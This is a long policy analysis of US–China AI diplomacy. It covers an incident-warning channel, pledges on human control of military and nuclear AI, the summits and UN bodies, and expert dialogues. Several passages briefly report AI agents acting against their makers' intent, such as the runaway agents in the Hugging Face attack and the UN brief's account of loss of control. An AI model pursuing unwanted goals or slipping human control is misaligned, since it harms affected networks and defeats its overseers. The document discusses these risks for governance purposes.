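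A government can't warn its rival about an AI incident until it learns of the incident itself. If the two governments promised to warn each other within 24 hours of learning about an incident, but an American company had 15 days to report it, Washington could keep its promise and still send the warning on the sixteenth day. Companies can report sooner than the law requires, and officials sometimes learn of an incident from the press or the victim, but a government can't promise a rival that either will happen. For the channel to work within hours, both countries would need a short reporting deadline that covers intrusions into foreign systems, even when no one is hurt.

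### Objections to the channel

A warning can reveal to a rival that an American company could not control its agents, and perhaps which defences failed. Triolo thinks the line could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan proposes "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and gradually share more. A first warning also needs very little technical detail. The receiver needs to know what the agent is doing in its network and how to stop it, but not how the developer trained it.

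The objection is strongest when an accident has stayed inside a laboratory, because the rival would otherwise never hear of it. Once an AI agent is in the other country's systems, that country may already have evidence, so there is much less to gain from staying silent. The channel could therefore leave out purely internal failures, though it would then miss some early signs of danger. Because American companies are ahead, they may also have more such incidents to disclose, and some officials in Washington will see that as a reason not to go first.

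A state could also use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Chinese hackers might break into an American power company, for example, and Beijing might then blame a runaway agent. Elmgren and Koh's exclusion of hostile acts does not solve this, because a dishonest sender would not call the attack hostile. But a government can tell the same lie at a press conference, and a formal warning at least commits it to dates and technical details that the victim can compare with its logs. The story becomes less credible if the activity continues after the sender claims to have stopped it, or moves towards targets useful only for espionage. The victim could raise these discrepancies in the review that Godek and Elmgren propose.

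A warning sent through the channel is weaker than verification, because a well-prepared attacker could make an operation resemble an accident, and genuine runaway agents may do things that look purposeful. The receiver should therefore treat a warning as a reason to wait and investigate while keeping its defences up. The channel would be dangerous only if officials treated an explanation as proof of innocence.

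Another worry, justified by the record of the older US–China lines, is that nobody will answer. Elmgren and Koh note that the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They recommend regular exchanges when nothing is wrong, so that the people at each end know each other and the equipment works. Kelly and colleagues make a similar case, calling in their title for "a habit of talking". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hopes for a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to discuss incidents as they unfold. Routine contact would probably help with confusion and slow procedures, but it would help less if the Chinese leadership had decided not to talk.

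The older crisis calls mostly needed someone to pick up, but a warning can do some good even if no one replies. If Washington sends a message that an American AI agent is in a Chinese network and has no hostile purpose, Chinese officials can still read it and act on it.

A bigger problem may be that the government with the accident never sends a message. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing manages its open models. But according to the summary of the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would "shut the door rather than share what happened". One epidemic is limited evidence about a different kind of emergency, and Beijing would have a strong reason to speak if American retaliation seemed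 likely. The Medicare case also shows that an open society can be slow to disclose an incident, even when the victim is a friend.

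## Pledges to keep humans in command of weapons

The incident channel is for AI systems that act without orders. The two governments have also discussed who should stay in charge of military AI systems that act on orders. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By the American account, Trump and Xi extended the idea to all major military actions in November 2026. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems, so the value of both pledges depends heavily on their wording and on what each government does at home to carry them out.

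### What each government published

According to the White House readout of their Lima meeting, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same sentence, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

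In both texts, the sentence appears in a passage on AI but does not mention AI itself. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI". The American readout, unlike the Chinese one, includes a sentence in which both leaders stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Perhaps Beijing did not want to publish anything about military AI beyond nuclear weapons.

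The wording of the 2026 understanding comes from Bessent alone. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, he told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he worded it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions.

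| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American wording | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Humans involved in "any military decisions"; no autonomy for "major military actions" |
| Where it appeared | White House readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese wording | The same as the American | AI always "under human control" |
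| Where it appeared | Foreign ministry readout, as the view of both presidents | Xinhua readout, as Xi's own remark |

No written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the agreement, according to VOA. The closest thing to an official American text is a post on X by the White House's rapid-response account, which repeated Bessent's first version. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, for The Epoch Times, reproduces the post and adds that the White House did not answer a request for further comment before publication. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump had rejected global regulation of AI a day earlier, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects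 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so he probably meant rules for the two countries alone.

Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention any military use of AI. Xi's sentence on AI safety and human control comes directly after his remarks on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. A later paragraph describes what both sides agreed on but doesn't mention AI. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, so his sentence doesn't show that the presidents agreed on anything new in Shenzhen.

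Bessent was at the meeting and seems unlikely to have invented a military pledge. But he presented it as one of the main achievements of the trip, so he had a reason to make it sound firm. Xi may have repeated his general formula, which the Americans then applied to weapons. Or the presidents may have discussed weapons, and Beijing preferred not to publish it. Either way, Beijing does not need to contradict Bessent, because an AI that is always under human control cannot run a war by itself. No Chinese official appears to have confirmed the military part, so for now it rests on the American account alone.

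### "Major", "involved" and "launched"

Bessent's phrases describe three different rules. One requires people to be involved in *any* military decision AI makes, which covers even a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, when the crew may have only seconds to react. Another bars AI from being autonomous in *major* actions, which probably exempts that gun. The third requires a person to be involved only when someone *launches* a major operation, so it doesn't cover what the software does afterwards.

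Neither government has said how large an action must be to count as major. A limit based on the number of troops or missiles would be clear but not very useful, since a single drone that destroys an early-warning radar could frighten a nuclear power more than a week of fighting at sea. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks count. In the same interview, Bessent complained about attacks carried out with Chinese AI models, which he called dangerous, but he did not connect them with the pledge. The 2024 statement avoids this problem because it covers every use of a nuclear weapon, however small.

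"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who chooses a target and orders the attack is involved, but so is an officer who has twenty seconds to veto the software's choice. Specialists distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an attack before the weapon can fire, and a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can stop it. Bessent's wording seems to allow either.

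Even a rule that requires human approval may not achieve much in practice. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions humans must make. Otherwise, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves 300 recommendations a day without time to examine them would still technically comply with the pledge.

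The hardest question is whether approving a plan counts as approving each strike. Suppose a commander signs a plan that sends 500 drones to destroy the radars along a coast over the next two days. The software decides which drone attacks which radar, and when. The plan meets Bessent's second version because a human was involved when the operation was launched. It meets the first only if the "action" is the whole campaign rather than the single strike. On the second day, the enemy may move a radar next to a hospital or a nuclear missile base, and the software would make a choice the commander never considered.

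The 2024 statement has a similar gap because its text does not specify when the human has to decide. A leader could decide today that a computer should launch missiles if certain sensors report an attack tomorrow. A human would have made the decision, but without knowing whether the sensors were right. Most people would consider this a breach of the statement's spirit.

### AI in nuclear command and control

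Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, computers, radio links and procedures that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its forces. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use a weapon, so AI could still do other NC3 tasks, such as sorting the warnings that reach a president, estimating how many missiles are coming, listing possible responses and relaying the order to a submarine.

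Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "unrealistic" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). He argues that both countries should also consider the potential benefits of combining AI with nuclear systems. He gives no examples, but a program that compares data from several satellites and radars might recognize a false alarm sooner than a tired crew could. That would give the president more time to think, and a ban would rule out a tool that makes human control more effective.

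A ban would also need a definition of AI. Early-warning systems already depend on software to separate a missile's signal from background noise, and there is no obvious point at which such software becomes AI. Each government could describe its own programs as ordinary automation and its rival's as AI. Sun adds that the two countries are unlikely to be open with each other soon about something as sensitive as nuclear weapons, and that they lack trust and good means of verification. A government that honoured a ban would have to give up useful software without knowing whether its rival had done the same.

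Supporters of a ban could reasonably reply to the first of these points that a president with full control over the decision may still base it on a false warning that a program reported with high confidence. They could argue that human control is partly an illusion once AI sorts the warnings. This is a good reason to restrict AI in early warning, but a complete ban would also cover much less dangerous programs, such as those that schedule repairs or find a working radio link.

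Sun prefers to break down nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the risk in each, and agree on red lines that both countries can accept. Cai has also named red lines for AI in nuclear command as a subject for talks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Neither has published a list of red lines. One possible red line is that no program may send a launch order. Another is that a leader must hear from a human analyst, not only a program, before responding to a warning. The second would be harder to accept because consulting an analyst takes time, and a government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has little time to respond.

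Sun also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle. Trump and Xi could have raised this with Vladimir Putin when they met him together in Shenzhen, but KJZZ reports only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks. Sun proposes later extending the principle to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, starting with unofficial talks to define which ones. Bessent's version covers far more than Sun proposed and lacks those definitions. Sun had advised the two countries to deepen their existing agreements before rushing into military talks, and so far they have done little to follow that advice in the 2026 understanding.

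### Why outsiders can't check

Satellites and radar can't verify either pledge, because both concern what software may do inside closed military networks. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether the order to open it needs a human signature, and a launched missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a program fired it. By contrast, each side can check the 1988 launch notices against the launches it detects.

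Letting foreign inspectors into a command centre would probably not prove that humans control the weapons. The inspectors might see an officer at a screen with a button marked "approve", but they would also have to find out whether the system has a mode that skips the button, and whether the officer has the time and authority to refuse. An engineer could then change the system with an update the following week. No government is likely to show a rival the code, since it would help the rival deceive or disable the system.

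Some indirect evidence of whether governments keep these pledges comes from the parts of their military doctrine they publish, from exercises, and from people who work on these systems and sometimes talk. Congressional hearings and a free press provide more of this evidence about the United States than is available about China. The pledges therefore probably constrain Washington more, because Congress and journalists can complain when the Pentagon ignores them. An American sceptic could object to this, but the same is true of a purely American rule on human control, which many in Congress want for other reasons.

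### Faster decisions in both militaries

Both armed forces are trying to use more AI. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. He wants it to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, Frudd reports. China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its enemies, according to Liao. Liao, who works for an American think tank, described the army's aims in general terms, so his account is not evidence that any particular Chinese weapon chooses its own targets.

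Neither effort breaks the pledges. A military command for autonomous weapons can still require an officer to approve every attack, and AI can speed up a decision by preparing maps and options for the person who makes it. Bessent said that the pledge has "nothing to do with competition" when asked how Washington could limit military AI with China and also win the AI race. His point is fair when applied to laboratories, because a country can build the best models in the world and still leave the decision to start a war to people.

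A pledge to keep humans in command is less convincing on the battlefield. If Chinese software can choose a target in ten seconds and an American officer needs five minutes to approve one, American commanders will want to shorten those five minutes. Chinese commanders are under the same pressure if they believe the Americans have removed the human step, and they can't check whether that has happened. This is the security dilemma again, because each side gives up human judgment to feel safer. A pledge would help most when both militaries could accept slower decisions, as they can before a war starts, and least once missiles are in the air.

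Liao also thinks the discussion lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war, widen it or make it last longer. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA. The drone plan described above could be one such scenario. Officers from both countries could say where a human would have to approve it, without revealing anything about their real systems.

### What the pledges can still do

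Even a pledge that nobody can check makes some positions harder to take in public. After 2024, a Chinese or American official who proposed an automatic nuclear launch would be contradicting his own president. The norm is modest, but officials in either government who oppose such a system can cite it. Other nuclear powers can also adopt the pledge, which is short, or explain why they won't.

The effect on each country's own rules may be larger. The people who write procedures for the new American command could treat Trump's agreement with Xi as a reason to require human approval, or they could ignore it, since Treasury Secretary Bessent doesn't give orders to the Pentagon. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills that aim to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US military adopts AI, including the Ultimate Human Responsibility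 in Defense Systems Act. Congress has passed neither. Such a law would bind American officers far more firmly than Bessent's interview does. Xi commands China's armed forces, so their officers have some reason to take his phrase about human control seriously, although he has never publicly explained what it requires of a weapon.

The pledges also give diplomats questions to ask at the next round of the SI Dialogue. American delegates could ask what "human control" means for a swarm of Chinese drones, and Chinese delegates could ask what "involved" means for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither side could be sure that the other's answer was true, but it could learn something from a refusal to answer or a different answer a year later.

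The 2026 understanding could discourage prompt and honest use of the incident channel. If an American military drone attacked a Chinese ship because of a software fault, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Under Bessent's wording, that message might also be an admission that the United States had broken its promise to keep a human involved. An official worried about admitting a breach may delay the message or invent a human decision. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing that a promptly reported accident does not count as a breach.

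## Summits, the United Nations and unofficial expert talks

American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi announced the same position some months later. Officials from the two countries also meet over AI at international summits and at the United Nations, alongside dozens of other governments. These wider channels have produced many statements but almost no commitments that one side could hold the other to. But useful information has passed through some of them, and they continued when the official talks stopped.

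### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. The declaration asks governments to study the risks together and write their own policies, but it doesn't require them to limit a model or to warn anyone about it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed on testing models before release.

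Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts wrote the latest edition. Xiao wants both governments to address two dangers from that edition, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted biological weapons, in a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). An international report is probably easier to quote in Beijing than a warning from an American company.

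The second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign its statement. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments, including Zhipu AI of Beijing, now called Z.ai. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is the most specific promise from these summits that covers developers in both countries. But each company sets its own threshold, and the commitments give foreign governments no right to check whether companies comply.

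France dropped the word "safety" from the title of its February 2025 meeting, the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and too much worry about safety, while the British government complained that the statement included too little on national security. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasized access to AI and its use in economic development. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration.

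Priorities in both capitals had changed by then. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes an American administration that talked more about AI's opportunities than its dangers, and a Chinese leadership that increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The hosts had their own reasons too, since most countries have no frontier developers to regulate and would like better access to the technology.

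Separate summits deal with military uses of AI. In The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a short call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China did not. One provision called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and over the work that informs those decisions. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower statement that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the third military summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration.

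| Summit | United States | China | Main subject of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Access and economic benefit |
| The Hague (military), February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Responsible use in general |
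| Seoul (military), September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Principles for military AI, including nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Responsible use of military AI |

A government that doesn't sign a text may still accept similar terms elsewhere. China rejected the blueprint in Seoul but agreed to part of its content in Lima. Neither China nor the United States signed in A Coruña, but nine months later, if Bessent's account is right, their presidents agreed that people should be involved in major military actions. Both governments may prefer to settle such matters with each other. Signing doesn't prove much either, since none of these texts is binding.

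The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) is more hopeful because it looks at what governments have written domestically. It finds the same four worries in very different countries: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds similar remedies, such as testing before release and prompt reporting of serious incidents. But these measures are domestic, and having similar ones does not oblige two countries to tell each other anything. The article also concedes that the worry about uncontrollable systems is the most disputed. American participants in the Geneva talks said it was the one the Chinese delegates treated as academic.

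### The United Nations

Beijing prefers the UN as a forum and Washington does not, largely because every government has a seat there. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. According to the UN's summary of the session, their purpose is to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides. That description barely addresses the danger of a clash between AI powers.

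The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates to publish yearly reports on AI's opportunities and risks. The United States objected strongly to the panel and asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. According to the UN's record, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote.

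The United States argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to the news aggregator Particle.news's summary, *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The panel cannot make rules, so the immediate harm to American companies is hard to see. But an American official could reasonably worry that a majority made up of countries without frontier developers might later use the panel's reports to justify rules for the few that have them. China's developers would face the same rules, but Beijing has wanted the UN to lead on them since at least the Geneva talks.

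The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting. The panel argued that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted the Canadian scientist Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

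The first session of the global dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. They discussed unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes the dialogue as a place to exchange practices and build common approaches. The dialogue gives countries without AI companies a voice, but two rivals are unlikely to tell each other what they fear most at such a large public meeting.

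The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack has more to do with the risk of surprise. It came out on 21 September, four days before Washington published the agreement on an incident channel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that three conditions met in a real system: a goal its makers did not want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It also warns that a local failure could spread across borders, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

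American and Chinese officials could use this definition in their own talks, so that neither side would have to accept the other's wording. The brief also gave both governments the same account of an American accident, from a body that neither controls. But the brief appeared ten weeks after the attack, and the panel has no power to demand a company's records. The panel can explain an incident afterwards, but it is far too slow to warn anyone while agents are still active.

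The two countries also hold separate gatherings with their own partners. In June the heads of frontier AI companies joined the G7 leaders' meeting in Évian, France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Xi opened China's AI conference in Shanghai in July. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among his guests.

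The latest UN meeting was a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which opened on 23 November. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, proposed common terms, comparable safety assessments and sharing lessons from serious incidents. At the close, he called on governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate French appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security. Guterres complained that two countries and a few companies hold the capacity to turn AI into weapons. On that view, a framework will achieve little unless those two countries join it.

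### Russia, and the three-way meeting in Shenzhen

Russia has played a small part in these efforts. It did not attend the Bletchley summit or the first military AI summit in The Hague. It voted for the UN panel, and Particle.news reports that Ukraine abstained because of a Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. In May 2026, Putin and Xi issued a joint declaration that included plans to cooperate on AI, among many other subjects. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reports that these subjects included the protection of rare tigers.

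Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Putin told the press that day that AI creates various opportunities and threats, and that the three leaders had talked about this, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, the Russian parliament's newspaper. A week later, the Russian news agency Prime reported him as saying that international cooperation on the use of AI had also been discussed at the wider Asia-Pacific summit.

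The joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, limits on international courts, and nuclear weapons, but none on AI. The White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Trump told NBC on the flight home that his talks with the leaders had mostly been about Ukraine, according to Mynet's *Dünyanın gözü Çin'deki Trump-Putin-Şi zirvesindeydi!*. The three leaders probably spent only a few minutes on AI. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) did not expect the meeting to change the big disputes over AI.

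The fourth point could still matter, because in it the three countries promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The declaration leaves out the principle of human control, but the dialogue would be an obvious place to try Sun's idea of bringing Russia into that principle.

Xi's remarks at the meeting also came close to the no-surprises principle. He asked the three countries to communicate before acting on major sensitive issues and to have mechanisms for preventing and managing crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He was speaking about relations between great powers in general, and the article does not connect his remarks with AI.

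The frontier models that worry Washington and Beijing are American and Chinese, although Putin says that Russian AI developers can compete internationally, as *Argumenty i Fakty*, a Russian weekly, reported from the same trip. Russia therefore matters here mainly as a nuclear power whose networks a stray AI agent could enter. The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so it does not cover that risk. The United States and Russia still have their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and could presumably use them to send a warning about an AI agent, although nobody designed the centers for that purpose.

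### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running unofficial talks on the subject began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy each bring a team of experts on technology and national security. Xiao and colleagues count 14 meetings by June 2026. Two foundations have paid for the meetings, which take place in neutral countries and mostly out of public view. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the teams met discreetly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss the subject themselves.

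Each team tries to learn how the other country decides on the use of AI in weapons, and whether both could accept the same limits. They have agreed that any use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. They have also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight or control.

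Much of their published work concerns definitions. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that the two governments had already published rather than negotiating shared ones. By June 2026, the dialogue had produced three reports on terminology.

The word "autonomous" shows why shared definitions are useful. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. In a 2018 paper for UN arms talks, China said the autonomous weapons it had in mind were, among other things, impossible to stop once started. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but can be switched off is therefore autonomous by the first definition and not by the second. If both presidents promised that AI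 would never be autonomous in major military actions, each could honestly believe he was keeping the promise while the other saw a breach.

Human control over nuclear weapons is the principle most likely to have passed from these unofficial talks into the official ones. Brookings published the experts' common understanding shortly before the Geneva meeting, about six months before the presidents announced theirs in Lima. The experts had tried to lay the groundwork for officials, and this was one of the few points on which the officials then agreed.

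The order of events does not prove influence, however. The United States had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, so American officials did not need to get the idea from a think tank. According to Sullivan's timeline, negotiations for the Lima statement also began before Brookings published anything about the experts' agreement. And the account of the dialogue's success comes from the people who ran it. The dialogue may have made a more modest contribution by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts did not object to the principle, and how those experts understood it.

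In an essay she wrote before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao recommended better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, and Bessent announced the exchange of testing methods in November. The case that these recommendations influenced the governments is weaker than for earlier proposals, because by then many people in both countries were recommending the same things and the Hugging Face attack had made them seem urgent.

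### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together computer scientists and some policy experts. They began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and were later held in Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai. Leading participants have included Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The scientists talk for a few days and then publish a statement under their own names.

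The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Six months later, the Venice statement called for governments to prepare for emergencies together, through model registration, incident reports, and plans for when a model crosses a warning threshold.

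The statements from the unofficial expert talks are more precise than anything in the summit declarations because the signatories did not need anyone's permission to agree. For the same reason, the statements bind nobody. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came very close to the red line on cyberattacks, and OpenAI had never promised the scientists to respect that line. But the Venice proposals include much of what an incident channel needs, and they were public two years before the two governments agreed to have one.

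### A Chinese counterpart for foreign institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley, and a group of governments later linked their institutes in an international network that did not include China. The British and American institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. For some time, a foreign institute that wanted to exchange findings with China had to choose which university or ministry to approach.

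The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gave foreign counterparts an organization to approach. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, it presented itself as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China in discussions abroad, and it also advises the Chinese government. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

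This arrangement suits Beijing because the government does not have to choose one organization to lead on AI safety, and it can take part in talks abroad without imposing new requirements on its own companies. It can also engage outside the UN, the venue it usually prefers. Foreign institutes are attracted mostly by the people involved. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, State Council adviser Xue Lan and Andrew Yao are all prominent in CnAISDA. A foreign researcher who explains a test to them has some hope that the explanation will reach people in government.

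CnAISDA is a limited partner for foreign institutes that want more than talks. It does not appear to be set up to test models. Several of its members do test them, and some check whether a model would advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but outsiders often can't judge the quality of that work. CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could run through CnAISDA's members, who have the necessary skills, but a promise on behalf of the Chinese government would have to come from a ministry.

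### Whether anyone with power is listening

Participants in unofficial talks cannot commit their governments or companies to anything. A Tsinghua professor has no power to order a Chinese company to open its models, or a Brookings fellow to change an American export rule. Xiao has observed that many experts on both sides share similar concerns, but people who think AI risk is a distraction are less likely to spend years in such meetings, so American participants could come home too hopeful about what Beijing believes.

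Supporters answer that experts in China are closer to power than the objection assumes. Singer and colleagues note that policy ideas there often reach the leadership mainly through academics, some of whom advise senior officials directly. They read one of Xi's 2025 speeches as a sign that people around CnAISDA may have influenced his thinking. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the Chinese leadership also backed the association for prestige, and Singer and colleagues could not identify any rigorous safety tests that it had brought about in China.

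Better evidence supports the value of unofficial contacts in a crisis. In 2020 they carried word of Chinese fears to the Pentagon, and General Milley then called his Chinese counterpart. The messengers had no authority over either military and needed only to be known and believed on both sides, which is easier for people who have been meeting for years.

Sun makes a more modest claim for these talks, calling them a supplement that keeps communication alive and prepares agreements that officials may later want. His view fits the record, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met five more times between their February 2024 session in Munich and June 2026, while the two governments held only one round of talks on AI risk. But the unofficial talks now also need to include people from AI companies. OpenAI had information about the Hugging Face attack before the US government did, so experts who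 want to prepare officials for the next attack will need the companies' engineers to take part.

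## Proposals to give notice of frontier AI development

The incident channel is for events that have already happened. Several researchers want the United States and China to tell each other about frontier AI work before anything goes wrong, so that neither mistakes the other's progress for a bid for dominance. The two governments have made no such agreement. The case for giving notice rests on theory and older agreements, and it raises the disputed question of what would keep the peace if one country came close to a decisive lead.

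### What the two governments could disclose

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) recommends that rivals share the locations of their major AI data centres and "updates on internal AI capabilities". Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft plan for an international halt to superintelligence. He thinks sharing this information would lay the diplomatic groundwork for an agreement with inspections and help each government see whether the other was approaching a model that could cause a catastrophe. Ultimately, he wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI later, and they would need this information to decide when to do so.

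The locations of data centres would be the easiest information to share. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large facilities, which satellites can already photograph. A rival would learn little from a list of these sites, but any large site missing from it would look suspicious. A government may refuse to list data centres that its armed forces use, and its rival would then wonder what they contain. A rival could also use the list to choose targets for an attack.

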